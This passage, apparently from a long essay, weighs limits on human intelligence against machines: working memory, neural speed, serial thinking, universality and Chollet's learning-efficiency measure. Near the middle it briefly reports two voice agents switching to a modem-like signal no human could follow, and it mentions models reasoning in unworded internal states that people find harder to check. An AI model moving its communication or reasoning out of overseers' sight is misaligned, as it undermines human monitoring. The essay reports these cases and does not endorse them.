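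Read doubts that the animals failed because they had no mother to teach them, since two females who never cracked nuts had offspring who learned from other adults. Read also doubts that they failed because stealing nuts is easier than cracking them, since nobody has reported a chimpanzee that learned the skill and then gave it up. These are good reasons, but nobody measured the memory of the seven animals that failed. Read infers from their failure that they can hold only two things in mind, then uses that limit to explain the failure. Other researchers analyse nut cracking as two steps, nut to anvil and then hammer to nut. On their analysis, even the chimpanzees that succeed need to hold only two things at once.

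Read and colleagues discuss a more direct experiment on gorillas and orangutans. The apes saw a grape that was out of reach and had to choose a stick to fetch it. When they could see everything and both sticks were long enough, they chose at random. When the experimenter showed the grape and the two sticks one after another and hid each stick, they chose the longer one even if the shorter one would have reached. They seem to have remembered the two sticks but forgotten the distance to the grape.

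Read and colleagues also point out that Ai had to remember only three places, although Kawai and Matsuzawa, in *Magical number 5 in a chimpanzee*, had credited her with a memory for five numerals. She touched the first numeral while all five were still visible, and the last was in the only square left at the end. If she remembered two places and guessed between the last two squares, she would be right half the time. She was right in 65% of 20 trials, and guessing this way would produce a score at least that high about 13% of the time. But 20 trials are too few to show that she was guessing. By the same count, Ayumu had to remember four places, because all five numerals were hidden before he touched any of them. Read and colleagues avoid this conclusion by denying that he was using working memory.

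Another study, by Völter and colleagues in 2019, is harder to reconcile with a limit of three things. Chimpanzees searched for food in a row of boxes and had to avoid the ones they had already emptied. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology's *Chimpanzees' working memory similar to ours* gives the result in its title, but adds that chimpanzees, unlike people, did not use search strategies to make the task easier. Read and colleagues rightly object that the study compared the best chimpanzees with average children. They also remove a chimpanzee called Kofi from part of their analysis as an outlier. With six boxes that moved around between choices, Kofi opened an average of 5.67 before making a mistake, while seven-year-old children managed 4.0. Leaving him out of an average makes sense, but no chimpanzee should do that well if the limit applies to the whole species.

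Two or three items is therefore a reasonable guess for most apes on most tasks, though the evidence is thin. Read and colleagues put the limit at 2 ± 1 for chimpanzees and 7 ± 2 for humans, which makes the gap look too wide. People reach seven when they can rehearse and group items, which apes do much less, if at all. Cowan's way of counting gives two or three for apes and about four for humans.

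### Whether working memory made us human

A gap of one or two places in working memory could still matter a great deal. Read thinks a mind needs at least three places for recursion, which means applying a procedure to its own result, as in "the friend of the sister of the king". If that is right, one more place made a new kind of thought possible, much as Cantlon and Piantadosi argue that a small increase in capacity can carry a species over a threshold. This is one of the more precise reasons to expect that intelligence can go beyond the human level. If apes cannot grasp whatever needs a third or fourth place, people presumably cannot grasp whatever needs a ninth, and an engineer could build a mind with forty places.

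Children are a problem for this account. Read and colleagues estimate that an adult chimpanzee has the working memory of a child of about four or five. Children that age tell stories, ask why and use sentences inside other sentences, and no chimpanzee does any of this. If their working memories are equally large, something else must explain the difference. Read mentions one candidate, a separate store for speech sounds that may exist only in humans. But that would be a special ability for language, so a larger general store would not fully explain the difference.

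Comparisons between people also don't establish whether a larger working memory improves reasoning. Children who do well on working memory tests tend to do well at school, and Read and colleagues cite a finding that the tests at age five predict school results six years later better than IQ does. But they also cite research suggesting that working memory and reasoning are correlated because both depend on the control of attention. If so, a child who is good at ignoring distractions will do better on both kinds of test, however much the child can hold in mind.

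A larger working memory was probably part of what made humans different, but probably not all of it. We can't work out from apes how much a mind would gain if it could hold forty items in working memory instead of four.

### What a pencil can and cannot do

In the post that Towell disputes, François Chollet gives a reason not to expect much from a machine with a huge working memory. He says that people can also get most of machines' advantages in speed, memory and recall from external aids, meaning writing, diagrams, computers and other tools that do part of the work of memory or calculation. A notebook, for example, has room for far more than four items.

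Towell replies that a notebook stores items but doesn't relate them. Someone can write down 500 variables and look up any of them, but still has to think about them a few at a time. However good the notes, this person would miss a pattern that involves all 500 variables and doesn't show up in any small group of them. Towell's example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins from interactions among thousands of their parts.

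The purest case of such a pattern is parity, which is whether the number of ones in a row of bits is odd or even. If coin tosses set each of 500 bits to one or zero, someone who has seen 499 of them still has only a 50% chance of guessing the parity, because the last bit is equally likely to make the count odd or even. By Towell's argument, parity should be far beyond a mind with four places.

A person can very easily work out whether a row of 500 bits has an odd or even number of ones. They start with the word "even" and go along the row, switching between "even" and "odd" at each one. For the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, the word becomes odd, stays odd, becomes even and becomes odd again. The person only has to remember the current word and their place in the row. At one bit a second, 500 bits take eight minutes and 20 seconds. The answer depends on all 500 bits together, but this method never relates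 more than two things at once.

The same method works on the problems that Halford's experts couldn't solve. To find a five-way interaction among 32 bars, a person can subtract the bars in pairs to get 16 differences, subtract those in pairs to get eight, and continue until one number is left. That takes 31 subtractions, which a careful schoolchild could do on paper. So Towell's argument doesn't work as it stands, because a person with a small working memory may still be able to find a pattern that no small group reveals.

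This method gives people an answer, but having it may not feel like understanding. Someone who has done the 31 subtractions knows the size of the five-way interaction but may have no better sense than before of what it means for cakes.

### Finding the rule

In both examples, somebody already knew the method. Towell's argument is stronger when people have to discover the rule for themselves.

A box has 500 switches and a lamp, which lights whenever an odd number of the switches in some hidden group are on. Someone watches the box while the switches change at random and tries to predict the lamp. There are 2⁵⁰⁰ possible groups, a number with 151 digits. A guess that is wrong about a single switch will predict the lamp correctly only half the time, no better than a guess that is wrong about all of them, so the watcher can't improve a guess little by little.

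How hard this is depends on what else the person knows and can do. Someone who suspects the type of rule and can touch the box can flip each switch once and see whether the lamp changes, which takes 500 flips. Someone who knows the type of rule but can only watch needs a little over 500 observations and roughly 40 million small steps of algebra, which would take more than a year of nonstop work at one step a second. If the lamp sometimes flickers at random, the algebra fails, and the problem becomes so hard that cryptographers have based codes on it. Someone who doesn't know what type of rule to look for may never think to check whether a count is odd.

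A larger working memory might let a mind notice a rule that connects six or seven variables without first guessing that the rule exists. But it wouldn't help much with the number of possible groupings, which quickly becomes too large for any mind to check as variables are added. The table shows how long it would take to check every grouping of two or more variables, for a person who checks one a second and a machine that checks a billion a second.

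| Variables | Groupings | Person | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11 | 11 seconds | Almost no time |
| 10 | 1,013 | 17 minutes | Almost no time |
| 20 | About 1 million | 12 days | A thousandth of a second |
| 30 | About 1.1 billion | 34 years | 1 second |
| 40 | About 1.1 trillion | 35,000 years | 18 minutes |
| 70 | About 1.2 thousand billion billion | 37 trillion years | 37,000 years |

A person with a pencil can work through 20 variables in a couple of weeks, and 30 could take a career. The machine is a billion times faster, so it can handle about 30 more variables in the same time, but beyond that it also needs a shortcut.

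So when people know a method made of small steps, limited memory slows them down, and they can compensate by working longer. They also have to work carefully, because even rare slips add up over hundreds of steps. If the method would take 35,000 years, they can't finish it, whether we call the obstacle time or memory. When nobody knows what sort of rule to look for, the limit may be on which ideas occur to people at all. Written notes help least with that problem, because they contain only what somebody has already thought of.

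Chollet's list of external aids includes computers, which can relate pieces of information as well as store them. People use computers to solve problems with thousands of variables. But if the computer finds the pattern and the person reads the result, the computer has done what the person's working memory could not. Such cases are therefore a weak argument against machines having an advantage.

### What a million tokens amount to

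Language models can already take a very large amount of text into account at once. This amount, called the context window, is counted in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists a window of a million tokens for Anthropic's model of that name, or about eight ordinary novels.

Everything in the window stays available to the model, so this million isn't directly comparable with our four. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) draws this distinction when it adapts a human test of working memory for language models. The model receives a record of everything that has happened so far, so it doesn't have to keep anything in mind, but it still has to pick out what matters, update it and act on it. The same paper mentions an earlier finding that GPT-4, which could take in thousands of words at the time, had a capacity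 similar to people's on the n-back test. In this test, one has to say whether the current item matches the one a set number of places earlier.

According to *SCOUT* (2026), the leading models are nearly perfect at needle-in-a-haystack tests, where they have to find one planted fact in a long text. They do worse when the text only implies the answer or spreads it over several places. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) compares questions that depend on one fact in the text with questions that depend on two. Most of the models did very well with one fact, at least in short and medium texts. GPT-4.1, a fairly old model, still scored 81% with a million tokens. Scores dropped more with two facts, even for models that had done very well with one.

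The GraphWalks test separates finding from combining more cleanly. It fills the model's context window with a list of links between points. In one task, the model must name every point that links directly to a given point, which requires finding all the matching entries. In the other, it must name the points that can be reached from a given point in a certain number of steps, which requires following links from one entry to the next. Agentpedia reports Anthropic's scores for two of its 2026 models, on a scale where 100 means no missed points and no wrong ones.

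| Task and length of text | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct links, 1 million tokens | 97.5 | 83.3 |
| Following links, 256,000 tokens | 91.1 | 85.9 |
| Following links, 1 million tokens | 79.4 | 68.1 |

With the same amount of text, Mythos 5 hardly ever misses a direct link but makes many more mistakes when it has to follow a chain of links. No person could do either task in their head, and either would take weeks on paper.

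More realistic work is harder still. In Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA*, models have to combine information from long, disorganised medical records, as people who review insurance claims do. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, passes 43.9% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra passes 41.7%. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested slightly older models, including GPT 5.4 and Opus 4.6. Several did well on the easier tasks, but all got much worse as the tasks became harder.

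It is less clear whether models have anything like our limit of four. *Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength* (2026) tested five older models on chains of relationships between people, such as the friend of somebody's parent. Average accuracy fell from 93.0% at the third level of complexity to 82.4% at the sixth. If the models had a fixed chance of error at each link, doubling the length of the chain would have lowered accuracy to about 86%, so most of the fall looks like an accumulation of small errors. Accuracy did not collapse at the fifth level as it did for Halford's experts with five-way interactions. But a model can follow a chain one link at a time, while a five-way interaction is much harder to break into steps. *Evaluating Relational Reasoning in LLMs with REL* (2026) tested models on problems that require handling several relations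 at the same time, and found that performance can fall substantially as the number of relations grows.

Models can also write things down. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 improves its work on long tasks by using its own notes. To find the parity of 500 bits, a model can write out the running answer after each bit, as a person would, or write a one-line program that computes it almost at once.

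## Slow neurons and one-at-a-time thinking

Breaking a problem into small steps saves memory but takes more time, so it matters how fast a mind can take each step. A neuron needs several milliseconds to respond to its inputs, which is extremely slow compared with electronics. The brain makes up for this by running tens of billions of neurons at once, but deliberate thought, such as doing a sum or weighing up a chess move, still goes one step at a time. Slow neurons and step-by-step thinking are separate limits, though people often treat them as one. A machine could easily have parts much faster than neurons and still have to think one step at a time.

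### A hundred steps in half a second

In the early 1980s, the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard realised that slow neurons leave the brain very little time for a quick judgement. Feldman, Fanty and colleagues (1987), in *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks*, set the argument out in a few lines. People can name a picture, or decide whether a sound is an English noun, in about half a second. If a neuron takes 5 milliseconds to react, then the longest chain of neurons that can react one after another in that time has

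500 ÷ 5 = 100 steps.

The best AI programs of the 1980s needed millions of steps for the same tasks and were much less general.

*Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge* (Feldman, 1986) uses this hundred-step rule to exclude any theory that the brain works like a conventional computer, carrying out one stored instruction after another. The brain must do a huge amount of work in each step. For example, most people looking at a line drawing of a cube can see either of two corners as the nearer one. When their view flips, their judgement of every other corner and edge flips with it, in less than a second. A network can do this in a few rounds if compatible judgements strengthen one another and conflicting judgements weaken one another.

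The rule applies only to quick judgements. An hour is long enough for 720,000 steps of 5 milliseconds, although deliberate thought uses them inefficiently, since adding two digits in one's head takes about a hundred. The rule also doesn't suggest a limit for machines. Feldman and colleagues noted that electronic switches were already a million times faster than neurons, so a machine that took the same hundred steps at that speed would name the picture in half a microsecond. But they also noted that a neuron connects to thousands of others, while on the chips of the time it was unusual for one part to feed even six others.

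### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that people perceive, decide and act at about 10 bits a second. One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options, so ten bits are enough to choose among 1,024. Meister suggested to The Transmitter thinking of the rate as the number of binary decisions a person can make in a second.

An expert typist copies 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, so the typist transmits about 10 bits a second. Typists rely on this predictability and slow down sharply when typing random letters. Most people type more slowly than experts. The New York Times (2024) cites a Finnish study of 168,000 volunteers who averaged 51 words a minute, or about 4 bits a second by the same method.

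Slow fingers do not explain the low rate. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory, so the looking and the turning happen separately. Competitors take in information while looking no faster than people produce it while typing. The table shows how Zheng and Meister get their figures for several activities.

| Activity | Information | Time | Bits a second |
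|---|---|---|---|
| Typing English | 10 characters at 1 bit each | 1 second | 10 |
| Memorising random binary digits | 1,467 digits at 1 bit each | 5 minutes | 4.9 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube | One of 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, or 65 bits | 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Memorising a shuffled deck of cards | One of 52! orders, or 226 bits | 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Playing StarCraft in the heat of battle | 1,000 actions at 1 bit each | 1 minute | 16.7 |

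Zheng and Meister consider many of their estimates reliable only to within a factor of two, and their figure of 7 bits a second for the game Tetris looks like a mistake. They assume 36 equally likely ways to place each piece, which makes 5.2 bits a piece, and the best players place three or four pieces a second, so the rate should be 16 to 21 bits a second. Reading reaches 28 to 45 bits a second and speech 39, though the figure for speech doesn't account for much of the redundancy in language. "About ten" bits a second therefore means roughly 5 to 50.

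Their figure for the senses is far larger. A single cone, one of the cells in the eye that detect colour, can transmit about 270 bits a second, and the six million cones in one eye could together transmit 1.6 billion. Zheng and Meister conclude that people use about one bit in every hundred million that reach them. The ratio depends on where one measures, because the retina compresses the signal before sending it on. Zheng and Meister put the capacity of the optic nerve at 100 million bits a second at most, and Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, cite an estimate of about 10 million. Even at the lower figure, the brain receives about a million times more than it acts on.

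### What the figure leaves out

The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski object that the limit applies to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement, which they say engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system. For example, someone who trips on a kerb and stays upright unconsciously makes dozens of rapid corrections. Sauerbrei told The New York Times that counting such signals would give a vastly higher rate, but he called the argument for the limit "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks.

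Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, explains that the measured rate is so low because it counts only what changes the outcome of the task. To turn one face of a Rubik's cube, a person has to position several fingers, steady the grip and correct by touch, but all of this counts as a single choice. The measurements also come from people using their bodies to do fixed tasks, so they cannot rule out a faster inner stream of plans and ideas. Elon Musk believes people have such a stream and, as Scientific American reports, hopes to get round what he calls a bandwidth problem by connecting brains directly to computers. Zheng and Meister predict that his brain would communicate through an implant at about 10 bits a second, a rate a telephone can already handle. Jiang thinks the size of any inner stream is still an open question.

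A more serious problem for the ceiling claim is that a low bit rate is compatible with any level of intelligence, because bits measure how many options a choice rules out, not how much thought went into it. A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so picking one takes about 5 bits. A beginner and a grandmaster who each think for a minute both produce less than a tenth of a bit a second, and so would a program that took a minute to find a better move than either of theirs.

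The rate does limit how much one person can learn. Someone who took in 10 bits a second, day and night, for a hundred years would acquire less than 4 gigabytes, which would fit on a cheap memory stick.

### Why decisions have to queue

Psychologists have studied the serial bottleneck, the limit that makes people make decisions one after another, by giving people two easy tasks at almost the same time. Harold Pashler reviewed these experiments in *Dual-Task Interference in Simple Tasks* (1994). In a typical experiment, a person hears a tone and reports whether it was high or low, then sees a letter and presses a key to identify it. If the letter comes well after the tone, people respond to it as fast as they would to a letter alone. If it comes almost immediately after the tone, they respond more slowly, and each millisecond cut from the gap adds as much as a millisecond to the delay.

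The usual explanation is that each task consists of perceiving, choosing and moving, and that people can overlap every step except choosing. Suppose perceiving takes 100 milliseconds, choosing 150 and moving 100, so either task alone takes 350. If the tone and the letter arrive together, the person has perceived both after 100 milliseconds and chosen a response to the tone after 250. Only then can they start choosing a response to the letter, so they finish the second task after 500 milliseconds, 150 later than if they had done it alone.

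Experimenters tested this explanation by making the letter harder to see. A faint letter takes longer to perceive, but if the choice about it has to wait anyway, the extra time should make little difference to the response. They found this when the tasks overlapped closely. Making the choice itself harder delayed the response by the full extra time the choice took.

Practice greatly shortens the delay. In 2001, Eric Schumacher and colleagues reported that some well-trained people could combine a spoken task with a manual one with almost no loss in performance. Psychologists still disagree about whether such people avoid the bottleneck or only pass through it quickly. But a practiced response to a tone is hardly deliberate thought, and Zheng and Meister point out that even chess grandmasters examine possible moves one at a time, although a player who could examine them all at once would have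 a large advantage.

A shortage of neurons doesn't seem to be the reason people think about one thing at a time. In one simulation, 2,000 neurons were enough to reproduce the simple decisions that monkeys make in experiments. A fruit fly navigates, courts and fights with fewer than 200,000, and by Zheng and Meister's count the human prefrontal cortex has enough neurons for 5,000 flies. They suspect the limit is inherited from the first brains, which steered a body towards food, because a body can only go one way at a time. They admit this doesn't identify what enforces the limit in today's brain. Jiang describes a related idea from the neuroscientist György Buzsáki. Brain rhythms have much the same frequencies in mammals whose brains differ several thousandfold in size, perhaps because every mammal's brain has to keep time with muscles that work at similar speeds.

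If either explanation is right, the bottleneck exists because brains evolved to control one body, and engineers don't need to copy it. They would still face problems that must be solved serially because each step needs the result of the one before.

### Faster minds, more minds and better minds

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes three ways a system could far surpass people. A speed superintelligence could do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence would consist of many lesser minds, organised so well that together they outperform anything that exists now. A quality superintelligence would be at least as fast as a human mind and much better at thinking.

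More minds can't always replace a faster one. In 1999 the cryptographer Ron Rivest published a puzzle that requires the solver to square a number, divide by a huge number, keep the remainder, and repeat almost 80 trillion times. Each squaring uses the previous remainder, so a million computers would be little better than one, unless somebody discovered the factors of the huge number. Rivest expected the puzzle to last about 35 years. The programmer Bernard Fabrot solved it in 2019 after running an ordinary processor for about three and a half years.

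Most intellectual work is easier to divide up than that, but human teams have to spend much of their time talking, at 39 bits a second per speaker. Machines can exchange information much faster. Xie and Alanwar describe a demonstration from early 2025 in which two voice agents confirmed that they were both AIs, then switched from English to a modem-like sound that no human listener could follow.

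The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge doubted that speed alone would amount to much. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) calls a mind that is merely faster than ours "weakly superhuman" and asks whether a dog with a very fast mind would reach any human insight after a thousand years of life. He thinks the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first.

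A thousand years of thinking would probably not give a dog any human insight. Running a mind faster gives it more thoughts of the kind it already has, and a dog has no language or notes with which to build one thought on another. People can build on earlier thoughts. They got from Newton's theory of gravity to Einstein's in about two centuries, with no better brains at the end than at the beginning. A human mind running at a million times normal speed would have two centuries to think in less than two hours, though it would lack the astronomers' new measurements and the company of other people. So Vinge's dog shows that speed cannot replace a missing ability, but it gives little reason to think that speed wouldn't help us much. Whether people lack some ability as dogs lack language is a question about universality.

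### Speeding up only the thinking

Suppose that a project takes ten years, nine of them spent thinking and one spent on building work, deliveries and waiting for experiments. If the thinking becomes 1,000 times faster, nine years shrink to a little over three days. The project still takes a year and three days, so it is only about ten times faster. Computer engineers call the general rule Amdahl's law. If thinking takes up a share *p* of the original time and becomes *s* times faster, then

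overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

With *p* = 0.9 and *s* = 1,000, the result is 1/0.1009, or 9.9.

| Share of the project that is thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Thinking takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 500 | 1,000 |

If half the time a project takes is spent thinking, even an infinitely fast mind would only double the project's speed. Proving a theorem is nearly all thinking, so the same mind would speed it up enormously. The formula treats the waiting time as fixed, but a fast thinker could shorten it, for example by designing one experiment to replace three.

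Narayanan and Kapoor make the broader claim that speed matters for few tasks, because few require long chains of rapid calculation or very fast reactions. When a task does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and people stay in charge of the whole.

Software projects in 2026 are a good test of this. *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, by Jarred Sumner, describes how one engineer supervising Anthropic's Claude moved a program of about 535,000 lines from one programming language to another in 11 days. At 30 characters a line, an expert typist would need 56 eight-hour days to copy out that much code. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, from the newsletter Engineer's Codex, reports that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent in about three and a half months, with one engineer doing most of the work. The engineer estimated that this would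 once have taken a whole team a year or two. If so, the project went three to seven times faster, and work that AI does not speed up would have taken at most 15% to 29% of the team's time.

A patient team could have done both jobs at human speed. But a company may never start a rewrite that would occupy a team for two years, so speed can determine whether the work happens. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that few tasks require great speed, but many benefit from it. They are also right, so far, about control, since human engineers directed both projects. Rewriting is an unusually favourable case, because the old program shows what the new one should do and automatic tests can compare the two.

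Teams of agents can also do a great deal of work quickly. CNN reported in October 2026 on an Anthropic project in which about 950 Claude agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the gene-editing tool. That adds up to nearly 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work for one person. But as of early October nobody knew what the enzymes did, and a biologist who had done doctoral research in Copenhagen said a team there had already made essentially the same finding.

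### Why language models also think in sequence

Language models also reason one step at a time, even though they have no slow neurons. Nearly all of them are transformers, networks that pass text through a fixed stack of layers. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 96 layers, which happens to be close to Feldman's hundred steps. Each layer can process all the input tokens at once. But the model writes its reasoning and its answer one token at a time, and it must run through the whole stack to produce each token before it can start on the next.

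A model that writes 100 tokens a second produces about 75 words a second, nearly 40 times as many as an expert typist. If it has 100 layers, each layer takes about a tenth of a millisecond, only 50 times faster than a neuron. Transistors switch far faster than that, but the computer spends much of its time fetching the strengths of the model's connections from memory. Better hardware could therefore make the same model run much faster.

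Engineers adopted transformers largely because they are quick to train. The whole text is available during training, so the model can learn to predict every word in it at the same time. Older recurrent networks carried a running summary from each word to the next, so they had to process the text in order.

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and realistic numerical precision can compute in one pass only what a circuit with a fixed number of parallel layers can. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, such circuits cannot solve some problems that require a long series of dependent steps. Merrill and Sabharwal argue that any design that is as easy to run in parallel will have similar limits.

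For example, somebody swaps five cups around on a table, and the model has to work out from a list of the swaps where each cup ends up. Under those assumptions, no transformer of fixed depth can do this in one pass for lists of every length. The task becomes easy if the model may write down the order of the cups after each swap, because everything it writes goes back through the stack. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that written steps extend what transformers can compute. A handful of steps adds little, but if the number of steps may grow as some fixed power of the problem's length, transformers can in principle solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows as a fixed power of that length.

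A slightly deeper stack of layers also helps. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) showed that problems like the cups become solvable in one pass if the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input's length. The model can combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, so 1,000 swaps take about ten rounds and a million take about twenty. Nobody knows a similar shortcut for Rivest's puzzle. These theorems describe what some transformer could compute, but training may fail to find that transformer.

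Writing every step in words limits how much information each step can pass on. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits, while the model's internal state consists of thousands of numbers. Xie and Alanwar cite experiments in which models did better on several tasks when they reasoned in these internal states without putting each step into words. They warn that such reasoning would be harder for people to check. An operator can also start a thousand separate chains of reasoning on the same problem and compare the results, which no chess grandmaster can do with a thousand lines of play.

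## Whether human learning is already universal or close to optimal

There are two well-known reasons to think that a machine with far more speed and memory than any person might still do only what people could do given enough time. First, people may already be able to understand everything that any mind could, so a better mind would only understand it sooner. Second, people may already learn nearly as much from their experience as any learner could, which would leave little to improve.

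### The case for universality

The physicist David Deutsch made the best-known case for universality in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He pointed out that a small change can sometimes let a system do everything that any system of its kind can do. Roman numerals, for example, need new symbols for much larger numbers, but if a digit's value depends on its position, ten symbols are enough to write every whole number, and an eleventh would not let us write any more.

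Computers made a similar jump. In 1936 Alan Turing described simple machines that read and write symbols on a tape, and proved that one of them could imitate all the others if given the right instructions. Nearly every modern computer can do this too, so it can run any program with enough time and memory.

Deutsch thinks people have made the same jump in understanding. We can learn to follow any series of steps, invent new words when we need them, and hand long calculations to a computer. If an alien or a superintelligence could explain something, it could in principle explain it to us. Chimpanzees have not made the jump. Nobody can teach a chimpanzee how Turing's machine works, and chimpanzees would not build a rocket in a million years unless they evolved into something else. People who accept the argument therefore don't expect a gap between us and a superintelligence like the one between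 chimpanzees and us.

### Which minds count as universal

Many adults never master algebra despite years of lessons, so anyone who claims that humans are universal has to say which humans. If the answer is only some people, they also have to say where the boundary lies and why a person just below it can't do what a person just above it can. If universality comes in degrees instead, there may be degrees above the human level.

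Defenders reply that a broken laptop doesn't show that working laptops can't run every program. They also think most people fail at quantum physics only because it would take them too long. Someone with fifty years, no other duties and an expert always at hand might well work through a proof that a great mathematician found in a week. This is plausible, but nobody has tried it. The claim is also very hard to refute, because one can always say that a person who failed needed more time.

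Another difficulty is that even very simple systems can be universal in Turing's sense. The Game of Life, a grid of squares that switch on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on, is universal. An ant's brain may be too, yet nobody can teach an ant long division. Defenders answer that they mean what an ant can learn, not what its neurons could compute if somebody rewired them. That is a fair answer, but it means Turing's proof no longer supports their claim. He proved what a machine can do when somebody else supplies the program, which doesn't show that people can learn every program, let alone devise it.

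*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that human intelligence isn't general in any meaningful way. One of its authors is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk had publicly objected that the brain is general in the way a Turing machine is, since it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt this, but argue that even if it is true, people have finite memory, time and attention, so they can deal with only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They say people feel general because they can't see the problems they can't deal with.

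A short calculation shows how tiny the fraction is. Suppose that a rule takes *n* yes-or-no facts and gives a yes-or-no answer. There are 2ⁿ combinations of facts, and the rule can answer each of them either way, so the number of possible rules is

2^(2ⁿ).

With two facts there are 16 rules, with five about 4 billion, and with ten about 10³⁰⁸. Storing a rule that has no pattern takes one bit for each combination of facts, or 2ⁿ bits for n facts. If a brain could store 10 bits at each of its 100 trillion or so connections, it would have room for one patternless rule with about 50 facts. A machine with a billion times as much memory would have room for one with about 80. Neither could store a patternless rule for sorting black-and-white pictures of ten by ten pixels, which involves 100 facts, one for each pixel.

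Goldfeder and colleagues are right that people are not universal in practice, but neither is any machine anyone could build. Every physical mind depends on the world having patterns. The calculation doesn't show whether some other mind could find many patterns we miss.

Even if people were fully universal, they could still be far from optimal. A home computer from 1982 and the largest data centre of 2026 are both universal, given as much memory as they need, but computers improved greatly between the two.

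### Understanding in principle

A person can also carry out a procedure without understanding it. A language model that uses a trillion connection strengths for each token does about two trillion steps of arithmetic to produce one. A person doing one step a second would need about 63,000 years to produce that token, which may be only part of a word, and would still not know why the model chose it. Go players sometimes have a milder version of this problem, when the best reason they can give for a move is that a strong program prefers it.

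Deutsch could answer that a trillion multiplications are not an explanation, and that if there is a good reason for the move, somebody can find it and teach it. This seems right for most of science, where short laws cover many cases. It may be wrong for systems that no short law describes, such as a cell in which thousands of details matter. A larger mind might be able to use a description of such a cell that is too long for us, although it is debatable whether that counts as understanding.

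It also matters whether people can foresee a solution. *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, gives the example of an air conditioner. Someone from 1517 who saw the design could not tell that it would cool a house, because nobody then knew how the temperature of a gas changes with its pressure. A patient teacher could probably explain it in an afternoon, so universality holds in this case. But without that teacher, people in 1517 could not invent the machine or predict what it does.

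The universality argument is therefore plausible only as a claim about what people can understand in principle. People can probably learn anything eventually if it has an explanation of manageable length and someone is willing to teach it. No one can produce a counterexample, because describing a thought that humans can't have would require having it, so the lack of counterexamples is poor evidence for the claim. Even if the claim is true, it doesn't limit how much sooner another mind could have an idea, or how many such ideas it could use at once.

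### Intelligence as a conversion ratio

François Chollet gives a more specific argument for a nearby limit. In a post written no later than 10 April 2026, when Towell replied to it, Chollet described intelligence as a conversion ratio with an upper bound and compared improving it to making a ball rounder. The ratio leaves out speed, memory and recall.

The post builds on an older definition. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, proposed to measure intelligence by skill-acquisition efficiency, which is how much new skill a system gains from a given amount of experience and prior knowledge. Leaving out some weights, the formula is an average over many tasks of

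(skill reached × difficulty of generalising) / (prior knowledge + experience).

Generalising is difficult when a system must perform in situations very unlike those it practised in. A chess program gets little credit under the formula if its makers filled it with chess knowledge. *chollet general intelligence test*, a set of notes on the paper, concludes that if two systems perform a task equally well, the one that started with less knowledge is more intelligent.

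A made-up example shows why such a ratio has a limit. Two people learn a card game to the same standard. Both start with 50 units of relevant knowledge, but one needs 50 units of experience and the other needs 950. If the numerator is 1 for both, they score 1/100 and 1/1,000, so the quick learner is ten times as intelligent by this measure. A third person with the same prior knowledge who needed no experience would score 1/50, so nobody who starts with that knowledge can score more than twice as high as the quick learner.

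For some tasks, we can calculate the least experience a learner needs. One example is a box with 500 switches and a lamp controlled by some group of them. Each look at the lamp gives at most one bit of information, so no mind can be sure which of the 2⁵⁰⁰ possible groups controls it in fewer than 500 looks. A person who knows the type of rule and may flip the switches needs only 500, so human learning is already optimal on this task.

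But someone who is only allowed to watch the box also has to do the algebra, which takes a person more than a year and an ordinary computer less than a second. Both learn from almost the same number of observations, so Chollet's ratio is nearly the same for both, though anyone who needed the answer this week would care only about the difference in time. A ceiling on his ratio is therefore different from the ceiling claim, which concerns everything a mind can do.

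### The best possible learner

Outside toy problems, the usual standard for a perfect learner is Solomonoff induction, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s. It considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far. A program that is *L* bits long starts with a weight of 2^(−*L*), so one that is ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much. Programs that make a wrong prediction drop out, and the method predicts the outcome with the most total weight among the programs that remain.

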